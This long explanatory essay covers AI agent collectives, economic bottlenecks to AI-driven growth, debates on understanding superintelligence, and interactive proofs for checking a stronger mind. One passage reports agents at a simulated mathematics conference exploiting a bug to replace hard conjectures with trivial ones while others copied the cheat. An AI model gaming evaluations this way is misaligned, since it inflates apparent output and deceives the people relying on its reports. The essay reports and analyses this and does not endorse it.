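A group gains in quantity if it does more of what its members can already do, or does it sooner. To gain in quality, it would have to solve problems that a member could not solve alone even with far more time. Researchers can test for this by comparing one agent's chance of solving a problem with that of a group whose members share the same computing budget. If the group does better at today's budgets but the single agent catches up as the budget grows, the group was only more efficient. Evidence of a gain in quality would be a set of problems on which the single agent's success rate levels off as the budget grows while the group's continues to rise.

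The experimenter would have to set a limit on *B*, because with unlimited time and memory one agent could play every member of the group in turn, and so do anything the group can. A reasonable test might give the single agent a thousand times the group's budget and see whether it still failed.

The group would also have to beat its own members working separately. If it does no better than the same number of independent attempts on problems where success is easy to recognise, it has gained nothing from communication. The problems should also be ones that can't be divided into independent parts, because a group can beat an individual at a million separate translations just by having more members.

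Zhang and colleagues' swarm comes closer to passing than the other examples, since it built a result from pieces that different agents had found. A simple further experiment would be to tell an isolated agent to change amplitude and phase together. If it then matched the swarm, the group's advantage was one good idea, which a single agent could have had. If it still fell far short after a much longer search, that would suggest the advantage was more than one good idea.

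Genewein and colleagues leave open how much copies of one model can gain from working as a group. They attribute the gains of today's AI teams mostly to working in parallel rather than to specialisation, which often just means giving the same model different instructions. In human organisations, specialists know different things because nobody has time to learn everything. Copies that share most of their knowledge have less to gain from one another, at least until they have had long, separate experience.

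## The case that bottlenecks will hold output down

Even if billions of machine minds worked together perfectly, they might produce far less than we would expect from their number. Most products need materials, equipment, experiments or somebody's permission as well as thought. Any of these can be a *bottleneck*, an input that limits total output however much the other inputs grow.

### One rise or faster growth

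In his 1998 reply to Vinge, Robin Hanson argued that faster thinking raises output only once. If engineers finish their calculations in half the time, some goods become cheaper to make and world output jumps, but it doesn't grow any faster afterwards. Suppose the world economy grows by 3% a year and machines double its output overnight. The doubling equals about 23 years of ordinary growth, but the economy would grow by 3% again the following year.

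Hanson also doubted that a mind could keep making itself smarter at an increasing pace. This would require each 1% improvement to be no harder than the last, but people usually make the easiest improvements first. For decades computers had made chip designers much more productive, yet chips did not improve any faster, because designing them became harder. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but at a steady pace.

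One weakness of Hanson's argument is that the speed-up may not happen only once. If machines think faster every year, a series of yearly jumps is the same thing as faster growth. Some of the extra thinking would also go into research, which is where much growth comes from. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe research with an equation that economists often use:

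d*Q*/d*t* = *qRQ*^*φ*

Here *Q* is the stock of ideas, *R* is research effort, *q* is a constant, and *φ* measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. Jones and Tonetti set *φ* at −2, which makes the growth rate of ideas *qR*/*Q*³. To keep that rate constant, research effort has to rise eightfold every time the stock of ideas doubles.

Suppose machines raise *R* a thousandfold, once, when ideas had been growing by 1% a year. The stock of ideas would double in the first three months. Growth would then slow, returning to 1% a year after about 33 years, when the stock had grown tenfold. Without the machines, the same growth would have taken 230 years. Hanson is therefore right about the long run, but the single rise he describes could amount to two centuries of progress.

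### Ideas that get harder to find

The value of −2 comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared the number of researchers in a field with its rate of progress. They found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

Genewein and colleagues reply that extra human researchers take years to train and cost a lot, but a company could start 18 times as many artificial ones within hours by taking computers off other work. This is a good answer at the present pace of progress. But if chips improved ten times as fast, the difficulty of improving them would also grow ten times as fast, and the number of researchers would have to nearly double every year instead of growing by about 7%. Growth in effective compute could probably supply that many researchers for some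 years, but they could do only the part of research that consists of thinking.

The philosopher David Thorstad made a broader case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). An intelligence explosion requires growth to stay very fast while intelligence increases many times over, and he thought the claim that it would needed much stronger evidence than anyone had offered. He pointed to bottlenecks, physical limits on hardware and the difficulty of finding new ideas. He also argued that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess.

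That last point depends on the scale. Chess ratings are defined so that a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 about a hundred to one. So if a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises steadily while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer, because a decade of fast growth doesn't show that such growth can last for several decades.

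Toby Ord, who measured the returns to larger swarms of agents, also said in 2026 that AI research by AI systems probably wouldn't cause an explosion, though he found one credible enough to prepare for. In his view, writing code may not be the bottleneck in AI research. Researchers also have to choose experiments, notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new kinds of system. Even if machines could do all of this, the work might grow more complex as fast as they improve.

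### Fast minds that have to wait

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, replied to Vinge in the same 1998 debate. He accepted that machines would reach human level and then run faster. But he argued that a very fast mind would still have to carry out experiments and wait for the results, and that it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and firms. A few such minds would make little difference to the world. Millions of them working together would bring impressively fast improvements but no sudden break with the past, an outcome More called "a Surge, not a Singularity".

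Simple arithmetic shows how much waiting could matter. Suppose that a project now spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments. If thinking becomes *C* times as fast and experiments *L* times as fast, the number of projects finished in a given time, compared with today, is

1 / (0.5/*C* + 0.5/*L*)

If experiments stay at their present speed (*L* = 1), even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the number of projects, because each project still takes half the original time.

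A better thinker might need fewer experiments, though, or could run many at once. Growing a hundred cell cultures together takes no longer than growing one, so a laboratory that can afford them can test a hundred ideas in the time it takes to test one. Running experiments at once helps much less when each depends on the result of the last.

Ord thinks machines may also have to wait for experience. He compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who has great potential but no practical knowledge of how a particular company or law firm works. He guesses that catching up with senior staff could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Copies could pool what they learned, but none could experience a financial crisis before it happened. They could study records of earlier crises, as people do, so the longest delays would probably affect only some jobs.

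### How easily thinking replaces everything else

Economists use a more general formula for combining two inputs:

*Y* = [0.5*C*^*p* + 0.5*L*^*p*]^(1/*p*)

*Y* is output, *C* is thinking, and *L* is everything else, such as manual work, machinery, materials, experiments and permits. All three start at 1. The number *p* sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually report this as the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ* = 1/(1 − *p*), which is low when replacement is hard.

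When *p* is −1, the formula is the same as the one for the project with experiments. With *L* = 1, it becomes

*Y* = 2*C*/(*C* + 1)

which rises towards 2 as *C* grows but never reaches it. The table gives output for other values of *p*, still with *L* = 1.

| *p* | *σ* | *Y* when *C* = 10 | *Y* when *C* = 1,000 | *Y* when *C* = 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
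| −1 | 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 2.96 | 17.6 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.33 | 266 | 250,500 | None |

The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches 0, output approaches the square root of *C* times *L*. Output has a ceiling whenever *p* is below 0, though the ceiling may be too high to matter much. When *p* is above 0, output has no ceiling, because enough thinking can make up for a shortage of anything else.

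The ceiling also disappears if machines can supply *L*. When *C* and *L* both grow tenfold, *Y* grows tenfold whatever the value of *p*. Most of the dispute is therefore about how large *p* is and whether machines can do the physical and social work in addition to the thinking.

When *p* is low, the total income earned by thinking can fall as the amount of thinking grows. In a competitive market with *p* = −1, where thinking initially earns half of all income, a tenfold increase in thinking reduces its share to 9%, because thinking has become plentiful while everything else is still scarce. Its total earnings fall by about two thirds. If machines did all the thinking and people did everything else, the machines could surpass humanity's intellectual output many times over and still account for a small part of the value of economic output.

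### Weak links

The best-known recent argument for a low *p* comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who calls the scarce tasks *weak links*. In the usual example, a faulty seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although nearly everything else worked. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

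Past progress in computing fits this picture. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an office computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Its user is obviously not 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti add that computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, while the amount of computing grew enormously. The formula gives a falling share when *p* is below 0.

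In their model, a machine can replace a person completely within a task, but one task can't easily replace another. They set *σ* at 0.3, so *p* is about −2.3. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now earn a share *s* of income, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

They assume that people's thinking work earns about a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in all of that work would then raise GDP by about 19% (the paper rounds this to 18%). GDP would rise by 50% if *σ* were 0.5 and would more than triple if it were 0.75.

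The formula holds the amount of work on every other task fixed, but in practice many of the people whom machines replaced would look for other jobs. If they all found one and did it as well as the people already there, the labour available for the remaining tasks would double. Output would then rise by about 48% with *σ* at 0.3, and would double with *σ* at 0.5. These gains are much larger, but still small given an infinite supply of thought.

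Jones and Tonetti also ran two simulations of future growth. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Income can't actually become infinite, so the second result means only that growth becomes extremely fast before something outside the model stops it.

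These results depend on some rough measurements. Jones and Tonetti estimated what share of tasks machines had taken over in each period by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, which they call a "heroic measurement". They base *σ* on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. A review of such studies gives an average of 0.3, but two recent studies give between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks.

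In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks that weak links explain most of the disagreement between economists, who often forecast a few per cent of extra output by 2040, and AI researchers, who expect far more. But weak links need not limit the harm that machines could do. As Jones points out, breaking one link may be enough to break the chain, so a system superhuman only at hacking could still damage the whole financial system.

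### Machines that do the other work too

The most direct reply is that machines won't stay confined to thinking. Robots could build factories, run laboratories and make more robots, and cheap thinking should speed up their design. If machines did every task, output would depend on the amount of capital, *K*, and on how much each unit of it produced in a year, *B*. Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest 20% of output and that 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital would then grow at a rate of

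0.2*B* − 0.05

With *B* at 0.4, roughly today's ratio of output to capital, growth would be only 3% a year. Doubling *B* would raise it to 11%, and quadrupling *B* would raise it to 27%. Replacing every worker is therefore not enough for very fast growth. The machines also have to keep getting better or cheaper.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the arguments and found that growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. Explosive growth usually means about 30% a year, which doubles the economy in under three years. They judged explosive growth about as likely as not by the end of the century if AI takes over nearly all work. They also noted that many objections depend on an elasticity lower than the values economists often report.

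Tom Davidson, who estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run at once, has developed another such model with colleagues. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises its result: growth can become explosive even with bottlenecks, provided that machines take over new tasks fast enough. The formula for weak links shows why speed matters. Even with *σ* at 0.3, the ceiling on output rises by 35% a year if the share of income going to tasks that machines can't do falls by half every year. If that share takes ten years to fall by half, the ceiling rises by only 3% a year.

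Jones and his critics may disagree mainly about how soon machines will take over tasks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on Bayesian Investor's personal blog, says that Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13% by 2040, apparently in a newer version of the work. The blogger expects at least 30% because he thinks machines will take over tasks sooner.

People also find more ways around a scarce input when they have more time. A film rental firm depended on postal workers while it mailed discs, but hardly needed them once customers could watch online. The effective value of *p* may therefore be higher over thirty years than over three. Some services will probably still need people, because many patients and parents want a human nurse or teacher even if a machine does the job well.

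### What output showed by late 2026

AI has changed coding more than almost any other work, so software is a good place to look for bottlenecks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the year before. Developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, increased their output by very different amounts at different stages of the work.

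| What developers produced | Output with AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The number of new apps also rose across four app marketplaces, but their total usage in the first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

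They estimate the elasticity between AI's work and the human effort that follows it at 0.25, which corresponds to *p* = −3. With equal weights, output could then rise by at most 26%. That is close to the 30% rise in releases, but the match is partly luck because their own model has several stages.

The study is strong evidence that writing code faster moves the bottleneck to the people who review, combine and release it. It is weaker evidence about total output, because one release can contain many more improvements than another and most companies' internal software is never made public. If an agent could also review code reliably, less human effort would be needed, and the old elasticity would be of little use for predicting the result.

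The effect on the whole economy is harder to see. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, since most of the equipment is imported. Including the effect of higher share prices brings the total to 0.6%. These figures measure the effect of extra spending and leave out the effects of using AI. Furman sees signs of higher productivity in November 2026 but calls them "debatable and not large".

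Four months earlier, he had guessed that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, according to Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). He expected yearly productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5%, not 10%. Perhaps a tenth of firms had learned to use AI well. Most had hardly started, and some had become less productive because they had hired people to work out what to do with it.

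Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, similarly found that AI had only small effects on productivity, and thought that productivity's recent rise probably had causes older than generative AI. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the more optimistic view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms were leaving the costly early stage of adoption and starting to benefit.

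The figures so far support the sceptics, but they are not yet enough to distinguish a permanent bottleneck from slow adoption, because if most firms barely use AI, its effect on GDP will be small whatever the value of *p*.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they also see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They argue that changes in people and organisations will determine the pace of AI's effects. A hospital, for instance, can install a new program in a day but may need years to change its training, legal duties and division of work. Competition should shorten such delays in many industries, though probably less where one organisation has a monopoly or the law requires a human decision.

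### Frictions on the machines themselves

Bottlenecks could also limit how many machines people build and how capable those machines become. Genewein and colleagues list seven possible frictions on the way from AGI to superintelligence, and for each they name something that might offset it.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new material for training | Simulations and material that AI systems produce |
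| Resources | Money, chips, energy or sites can't grow fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Current methods | Large neural networks never reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort or larger experiments | More and better artificial researchers |
| Abstraction | Systems trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning from raw data, or working in large groups |
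| Evaluation | Nobody can judge superhuman work quickly and reliably | Tests that AI systems write, and AI help for human judges |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits on AI | Economic and military competition |

Resources are the easiest of these to price. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a data centre campus using one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. Building the American campuses planned up to 2032, and starting on later ones, would cost $10.3 trillion over eight years. That averages 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on its railways, canals or electrification during their booms. Five of the largest technology companies will probably invest more in 2026 than their operations earn in cash, so they increasingly depend on outside lenders. Machine thinking therefore needs *L* as an input, and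 a shortage of power lines or credit could slow its growth.

The abstraction barrier is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues think that if the only science in a modern model's training data came from before Newton, the model would be very unlikely to reach general relativity, because it would lack the ideas of calculus and universal gravitation. They are probably right, but no single person from that time would have reached it either. General relativity took more than two centuries of new ideas, instruments and observations, and machines could also build up their knowledge in stages.

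New theories about the physical world need testing, and machines can't speed up a chemical reaction or an animal's growth enough to match the speed of their thinking. If progress depends on such tests, it may continue at the pace of experiments rather than computing.

Evaluation matters because a large output can be worthless. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. A count of accepted proofs would have shown a sudden rise in productivity because it would have included the proofs of trivial problems.

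Genewein and colleagues leave open how large most of these frictions are. They suspect the growing difficulty of research may be minor, since even a few hundred thousand artificial researchers should make some difference.

### Which output would match humanity's first

Machines will probably match humanity's intellectual output well before its economic output. Mathematics needs little besides thinking, and a computer can check many of the results, so *L* hardly limits it. The world's economic output includes meals, houses, journeys and medical care, and producing as much again would take enormous numbers of robots, factories and power stations. If *p* is well below 0, even unlimited thinking can't replace them.

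Machines might surpass all the world's mathematicians long before they surpass all its medical researchers. Chemists, biologists and engineers need laboratories and prototypes, and new medicines need trials that last for years. If machines produce promising drugs and designs faster than anyone can test them, their total intellectual output may stay below humanity's for longer than we would expect from their results in mathematics.

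Economic output could also catch up sooner than expected. An early sign would be robots that do most of the work of building factories and other robots, and that take less time each year to double in number. Another would be computing's share of income rising for many years while the price of computing kept falling. That would suggest that *p* is above 0 or that machines are taking over other tasks quickly, and Jones's historical evidence would no longer be a good guide. A short rise would not be enough, because high prices for scarce chips could also cause one during an investment boom.

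## Arguments over whether people could understand such a mind

If machines matched humanity's intellectual output, people would have many unfamiliar results to understand. Vinge's unknowability claim implies that they would fail if the minds that produced those results were far superior to their own. In 1998 Robin Hanson organised a debate about Vinge's ideas. According to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and for two weeks that September anyone could join the debate on the Extropians' mailing list.

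### What goals, economics and physics predict

Bostrom pointed out that Vinge had combined three claims about the Singularity: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came next. The first two could be true even if the third was false. Bostrom thought the third was a very strong claim, because it means that knowledge of the later world is impossible to get, not just scarce. People who believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they couldn't tell which actions would help.

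He himself predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. A superintelligence would also be very good at making the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values would know roughly where the world was heading. For example, a mind that valued only park benches would turn as much matter as it could into park benches.

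Bostrom admitted that it might be hard to work out which arrangement of matter best served a given value. People might also have no idea what living in such a world would feel like. In that sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but we might still predict much of what they did.

The weak point in predicting a superintelligence's behaviour from its values is the assumption that somebody knows those values. In 1998 Bostrom thought that its creators would know them unless they made a serious mistake, but he devoted several chapters of his 2014 book to how easily they could make one. If nobody knows a machine's goals, we can predict only behaviour that almost any goal would lead to, such as gathering energy and materials. The prediction that it would expand into space is of this kind, so it is more robust than the others.

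Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, argued that a prediction only has to show that some futures are more likely than others, which it can do by ruling some out. Einstein's special theory of relativity, for example, gives strong reason to doubt that anyone, however intelligent, could send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have proved that no computer can efficiently solve certain problems. People can therefore learn about the limits of a future technology without knowing how it will work. But they can infer little from these limits about what a machine would choose to do within them, and Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future societies.

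### Goldfish, insects and language

Hanson objected to the claim that we would understand a superintelligence no better than goldfish understand us. He thought goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, not because we are some distance above them on a scale of intelligence. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and much more restricted ones. People crossed the threshold between the two when they acquired general language. Superhuman minds might use concepts we don't have yet, but Hanson saw no reason they couldn't explain those concepts to us. He noted how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

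He also argued that while individuals may have a limit on how much complexity they can handle, humanity as a whole does not. Hanson had already written in *Incomprehensible Minds* that "given enough of us and enough time", people can understand just about anything important.

Dividing up the work suits things that people can study in parts. A Boeing 747's six million parts form about 18 trillion pairs, or some 2,250 for each person alive. Nobody has to study most of these pairs, because engineers design each part to affect only a few others. If every part affected every other, people could divide up the pairs and still not know how the whole aircraft would behave. The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1962 that complex systems without nearly separate parts might largely escape our understanding. But separate parts are easier to test, repair and improve, so machines would have reasons to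 use them too, and Hanson's crowd could probably study many of their designs.

Finney (1998) questioned whether insects are as ignorant of people as the usual analogy suggests. Insects probably don't understand anything, so he asked whether their built-in model of the world correctly predicts the human behaviour it covers. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is sensible because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off humans successfully without knowing anything about human society. Similarly, people might predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman thought.

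Finney shows that a very limited mind can make useful predictions about a much greater one, but leaves out the failures. A butterfly's instincts don't warn it that a farmer is about to plough up its meadow. The insects that live with us today are also the ones whose instincts happened to work, after thousands of generations of contact. People would have much less time to adapt to a new kind of mind, though they can learn within a lifetime and insects mostly can't.

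### What Vinge kept and what he softened

Vinge remarked that most people he had talked to doubted that anyone could build a human-level machine, whereas the commentators mostly objected to the claim of unknowability. He defended a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still felt the stronger claim was right, but admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view.

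Vinge wrote that over the previous five or ten years he had also come to find a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no more intelligent than a person. In humans, too, most of the brain's work is unconscious, including much of what we call creativity. Vinge imagined a creature much like a person but with extraordinarily good intuition. It would have something like the "society of mind" that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described, in which many simpler agents together produce thought. The agent at the top might seem no deeper than a human, while the agents below it sorted through vast amounts of information.

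Vinge's picture of a superhuman mind makes its character easier to understand than its reasoning. Such a mind might be easy to talk to, but its decisions could still be hard to understand. If its best ideas came from processes it wasn't aware of, it couldn't explain them to itself or to us.

In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and had little objection to the milder wording. He thought the main remaining disagreement was about timing. Most people would accept that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of progress, but Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

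Hanson also complained that the word "unknowable" discouraged people from thinking about the future. He asked Vinge to rebuke fans who told others not to try. Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans himself, and that if the change came slowly, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

One participant in the open discussion argued that people would never reach the Singularity, because enhancing their own intelligence would let them see further ahead as they approached it. Vinge, posting in the same discussion as Finney, agreed that someone who became greater than human might cope easily with the change. But he expected the change to be about as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and doubted that the same person would exist afterwards. A child differs so much from an embryo that "enhanced embryo" seems the wrong description. Enhancement might therefore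 produce beings who understood superhuman minds, but this would not show that people could understand them.

### Minds that are closed to some ideas

Philosophers have debated a more general version of the question. In 1989 Colin McGinn introduced the term *cognitive closure*. A kind of mind is closed to a property or theory that it can never grasp through its ways of forming concepts. A monkey's mind, for instance, is presumably closed to the idea of an electron. McGinn thought that human minds are closed to the explanation of consciousness. He argued that we can't learn how the brain produces our experiences by introspecting on them, or find the experiences themselves by observing the brain's cells and chemicals. He believed that some natural property of the brain connects the two, but that we cannot form a concept of it.

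If McGinn is right, a machine with different ways of forming concepts might understand things that no number of people could. Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with monkeys is misleading, because a monkey can't understand even the questions about electrons, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. His reply is fair for consciousness, but it doesn't cover questions that people can't ask. A person may also understand a question and never be able to follow the answer.

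Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argued in 2017 that a theory can be accessible to people even if they cannot picture it. Nobody has an intuitive feel for quantum mechanics, but physicists can write down, use and test its equations. Whether this counts as understanding depends partly on how much intuition understanding requires.

Some gaps in our concepts may also be temporary. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, expects that people will eventually meet things that their current concepts can't describe. He bases this on *computational irreducibility*, which means that we can find out what some processes will do only by working through every step. But he also points out that abstraction lets one concept cover many cases, as "big cats" covers lions and tigers, so people can describe more of the world without ever more concepts. A superhuman mind couldn't skip the steps of an irreducible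 process either, though it could work through them faster.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view to McGinn's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that any other being could. One of his arguments starts from the fact that a fairly simple computer can run any program a more advanced one can, given enough time and memory. If thinking is a kind of computation, a superhuman mind can differ from ours only in its speed, memory and programs. People can increase their speed and memory with machines, and they can learn new ways of thinking. He also argued that believing in a part of reality that nobody could explain is much like believing in magic.

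In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), the novelist said that humans have crossed a threshold that puts them "on an equal footing" with any other being capable of abstract reasoning. As an example, he said that a home computer from 1988 could do anything his 2008 machine could, except respond to events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day.

The comparison with computers doesn't prove that people could understand such a mind. Universal explanation requires the right program as well as the ability to perform any computation. Even the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few fixed rules, can perform any computation, yet nobody thinks it understands physics. Deutsch accepts that the right program is needed, and thinks that people have it and other animals don't. But this is a conjecture about human creativity, which the mathematics of computers can't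 establish.

Following every step is also different from understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, though he knows no Chinese. The man could follow the rules perfectly for years and never learn what the conversation was about.

People could follow every step of a computation without understanding its result. Davidson estimates that GPT-4 needed about 10¹² operations to produce each token. A person doing one operation a second would need 32,000 years to produce a single token. If all eight billion people shared the work perfectly, they could produce a token every 125 seconds and a 300-word page in about 14 hours. Together they would have followed every step, but nobody would know why those steps produced that text. One could reply that the crowd as a whole understands the page even though none of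 its members do, which may be true but would not help anyone who had to decide whether to act on its advice.

A defender of Deutsch can answer that an explanation need not include every step that led to a discovery. A teacher can explain a theorem without describing every nerve signal in the brain of the mathematician who proved it. If each of a machine's discoveries has an explanation short enough to teach, people could learn it without repeating the machine's work. The disagreement is then about whether short explanations always exist, and nobody knows of a general reason why they should.

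The Low Golden Willow argued in 1998 that people could understand a superintelligence in principle and eventually in detail, though the details might be out of date by then. The post compared this to an early personal computer trying to break codes that a much faster computer changes every day.

### Four things that understanding can mean

Some of these disagreements arise because "understand" can refer to several different abilities.

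| Ability | What it involves | Example from chess |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outcome | Knowing how things will probably end | Naming the likely winner |
| Predicting the actions | Knowing what the mind will do next | Naming its next move |
| Checking a result | Telling whether an answer is right | Confirming that a claimed checkmate works |
| Understanding a result | Knowing why it is right, well enough to apply the reason elsewhere | Explaining the idea behind a move and using it in another game |

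Being able to predict, check or understand something doesn't guarantee being able to do the other two. Someone with a copy of a chess program could predict all its moves by running the copy, without understanding any of them. A student can check a proof line by line without seeing why anyone would have thought of it. Conversely, historians understand a good deal about wars that nobody predicted.

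Bostrom and Finney argued mainly that people could predict outcomes, while Hanson and Deutsch made a stronger claim about understanding. Vinge first met the problem as a novelist, because novelists have to invent what their characters do. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* recounts that he once tried to write a story about a person with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." But a writer who can't invent a superhuman character's next remark may still be able to predict that the character will win the argument.

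### Knowing who will win

A spectator who doesn't know how to play chess can still predict the winner quite reliably from the two players' ratings alone when one is rated 400 points higher. That lead means odds of about ten to one, so the stronger player's expected score is 10/11, or about 0.91 a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half.

Predicting the moves is much harder. Even a spectator who could guess nine out of ten of the stronger player's moves would have only about a 1.5% chance (0.9⁴⁰) of guessing all 40 moves in a game.

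There is also a logical reason why a weaker player can't predict a stronger one's every move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. If you always knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. People who build a program that plays better than they do therefore can't predict its exact moves without a machine's help, but they can still be confident that it will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this combination *Vingean uncertainty*.

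Arbital uses a thought experiment to show that confidence in Deep Blue's victory doesn't come from knowing its moves. Before each of Deep Blue's turns in a chess game against you, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. In any given position, your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you would expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play badly. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something you missed, so your prospects are worse than you thought, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a mistake.

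Vingean uncertainty applies only partly to other activities. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it was trying to win and what winning meant. If a machine's goals are unknown, the forecast that "it will probably get what it wants" is not very useful. People could still infer something from what it built. If we found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity was for. Very simple games don't involve this uncertainty. Anyone can learn perfect play at noughts and crosses, so no machine can surprise a good player by playing better.

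### Checking the work of a stronger mind

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, and theoretical computer scientists have worked out how much someone with limited computing power can check. In an *interactive proof*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, a *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier* with very little computing power that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, some of them chosen at random. An honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover, however clever, has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

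Suppose a machine claims that two large networks are different, meaning that relabelling the points of one could never turn it into the other. You secretly pick one at random, shuffle its labels and ask the machine which one it was. If the networks are different, the machine can always tell, but if they are the same apart from their labels, it can only guess and will be right half the time. Its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is then about one in a million.

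A more powerful method, the *sum-check protocol*, lets the verifier check a sum far too long to calculate. For example, a formula *g* with 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible inputs. The machine claims that the values of *g* for all these inputs add up to *K*.

1. The machine sends a short polynomial *s*(*x*), which it says is the sum over the other 99 variables when the first one equals *x*.
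2. You check that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = *K*.
3. You pick a random number *r* and ask the machine to show, in the same way, that the sum with the first variable set to *r* equals *s*(*r*).
4. After 100 rounds no variables are left, and you calculate a single value of *g* yourself.

If *K* is wrong, the machine has to send a false polynomial to pass the second step. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If you choose *r* from *p* possible numbers, the lie therefore has at most a *d*/*p* chance of escaping notice in that round, and at most 100*d*/*p* over the whole exchange. With *d* = 3 and *p* around 10¹⁸, this is less than one in a thousand trillion. (For this to work, all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number *p*.)

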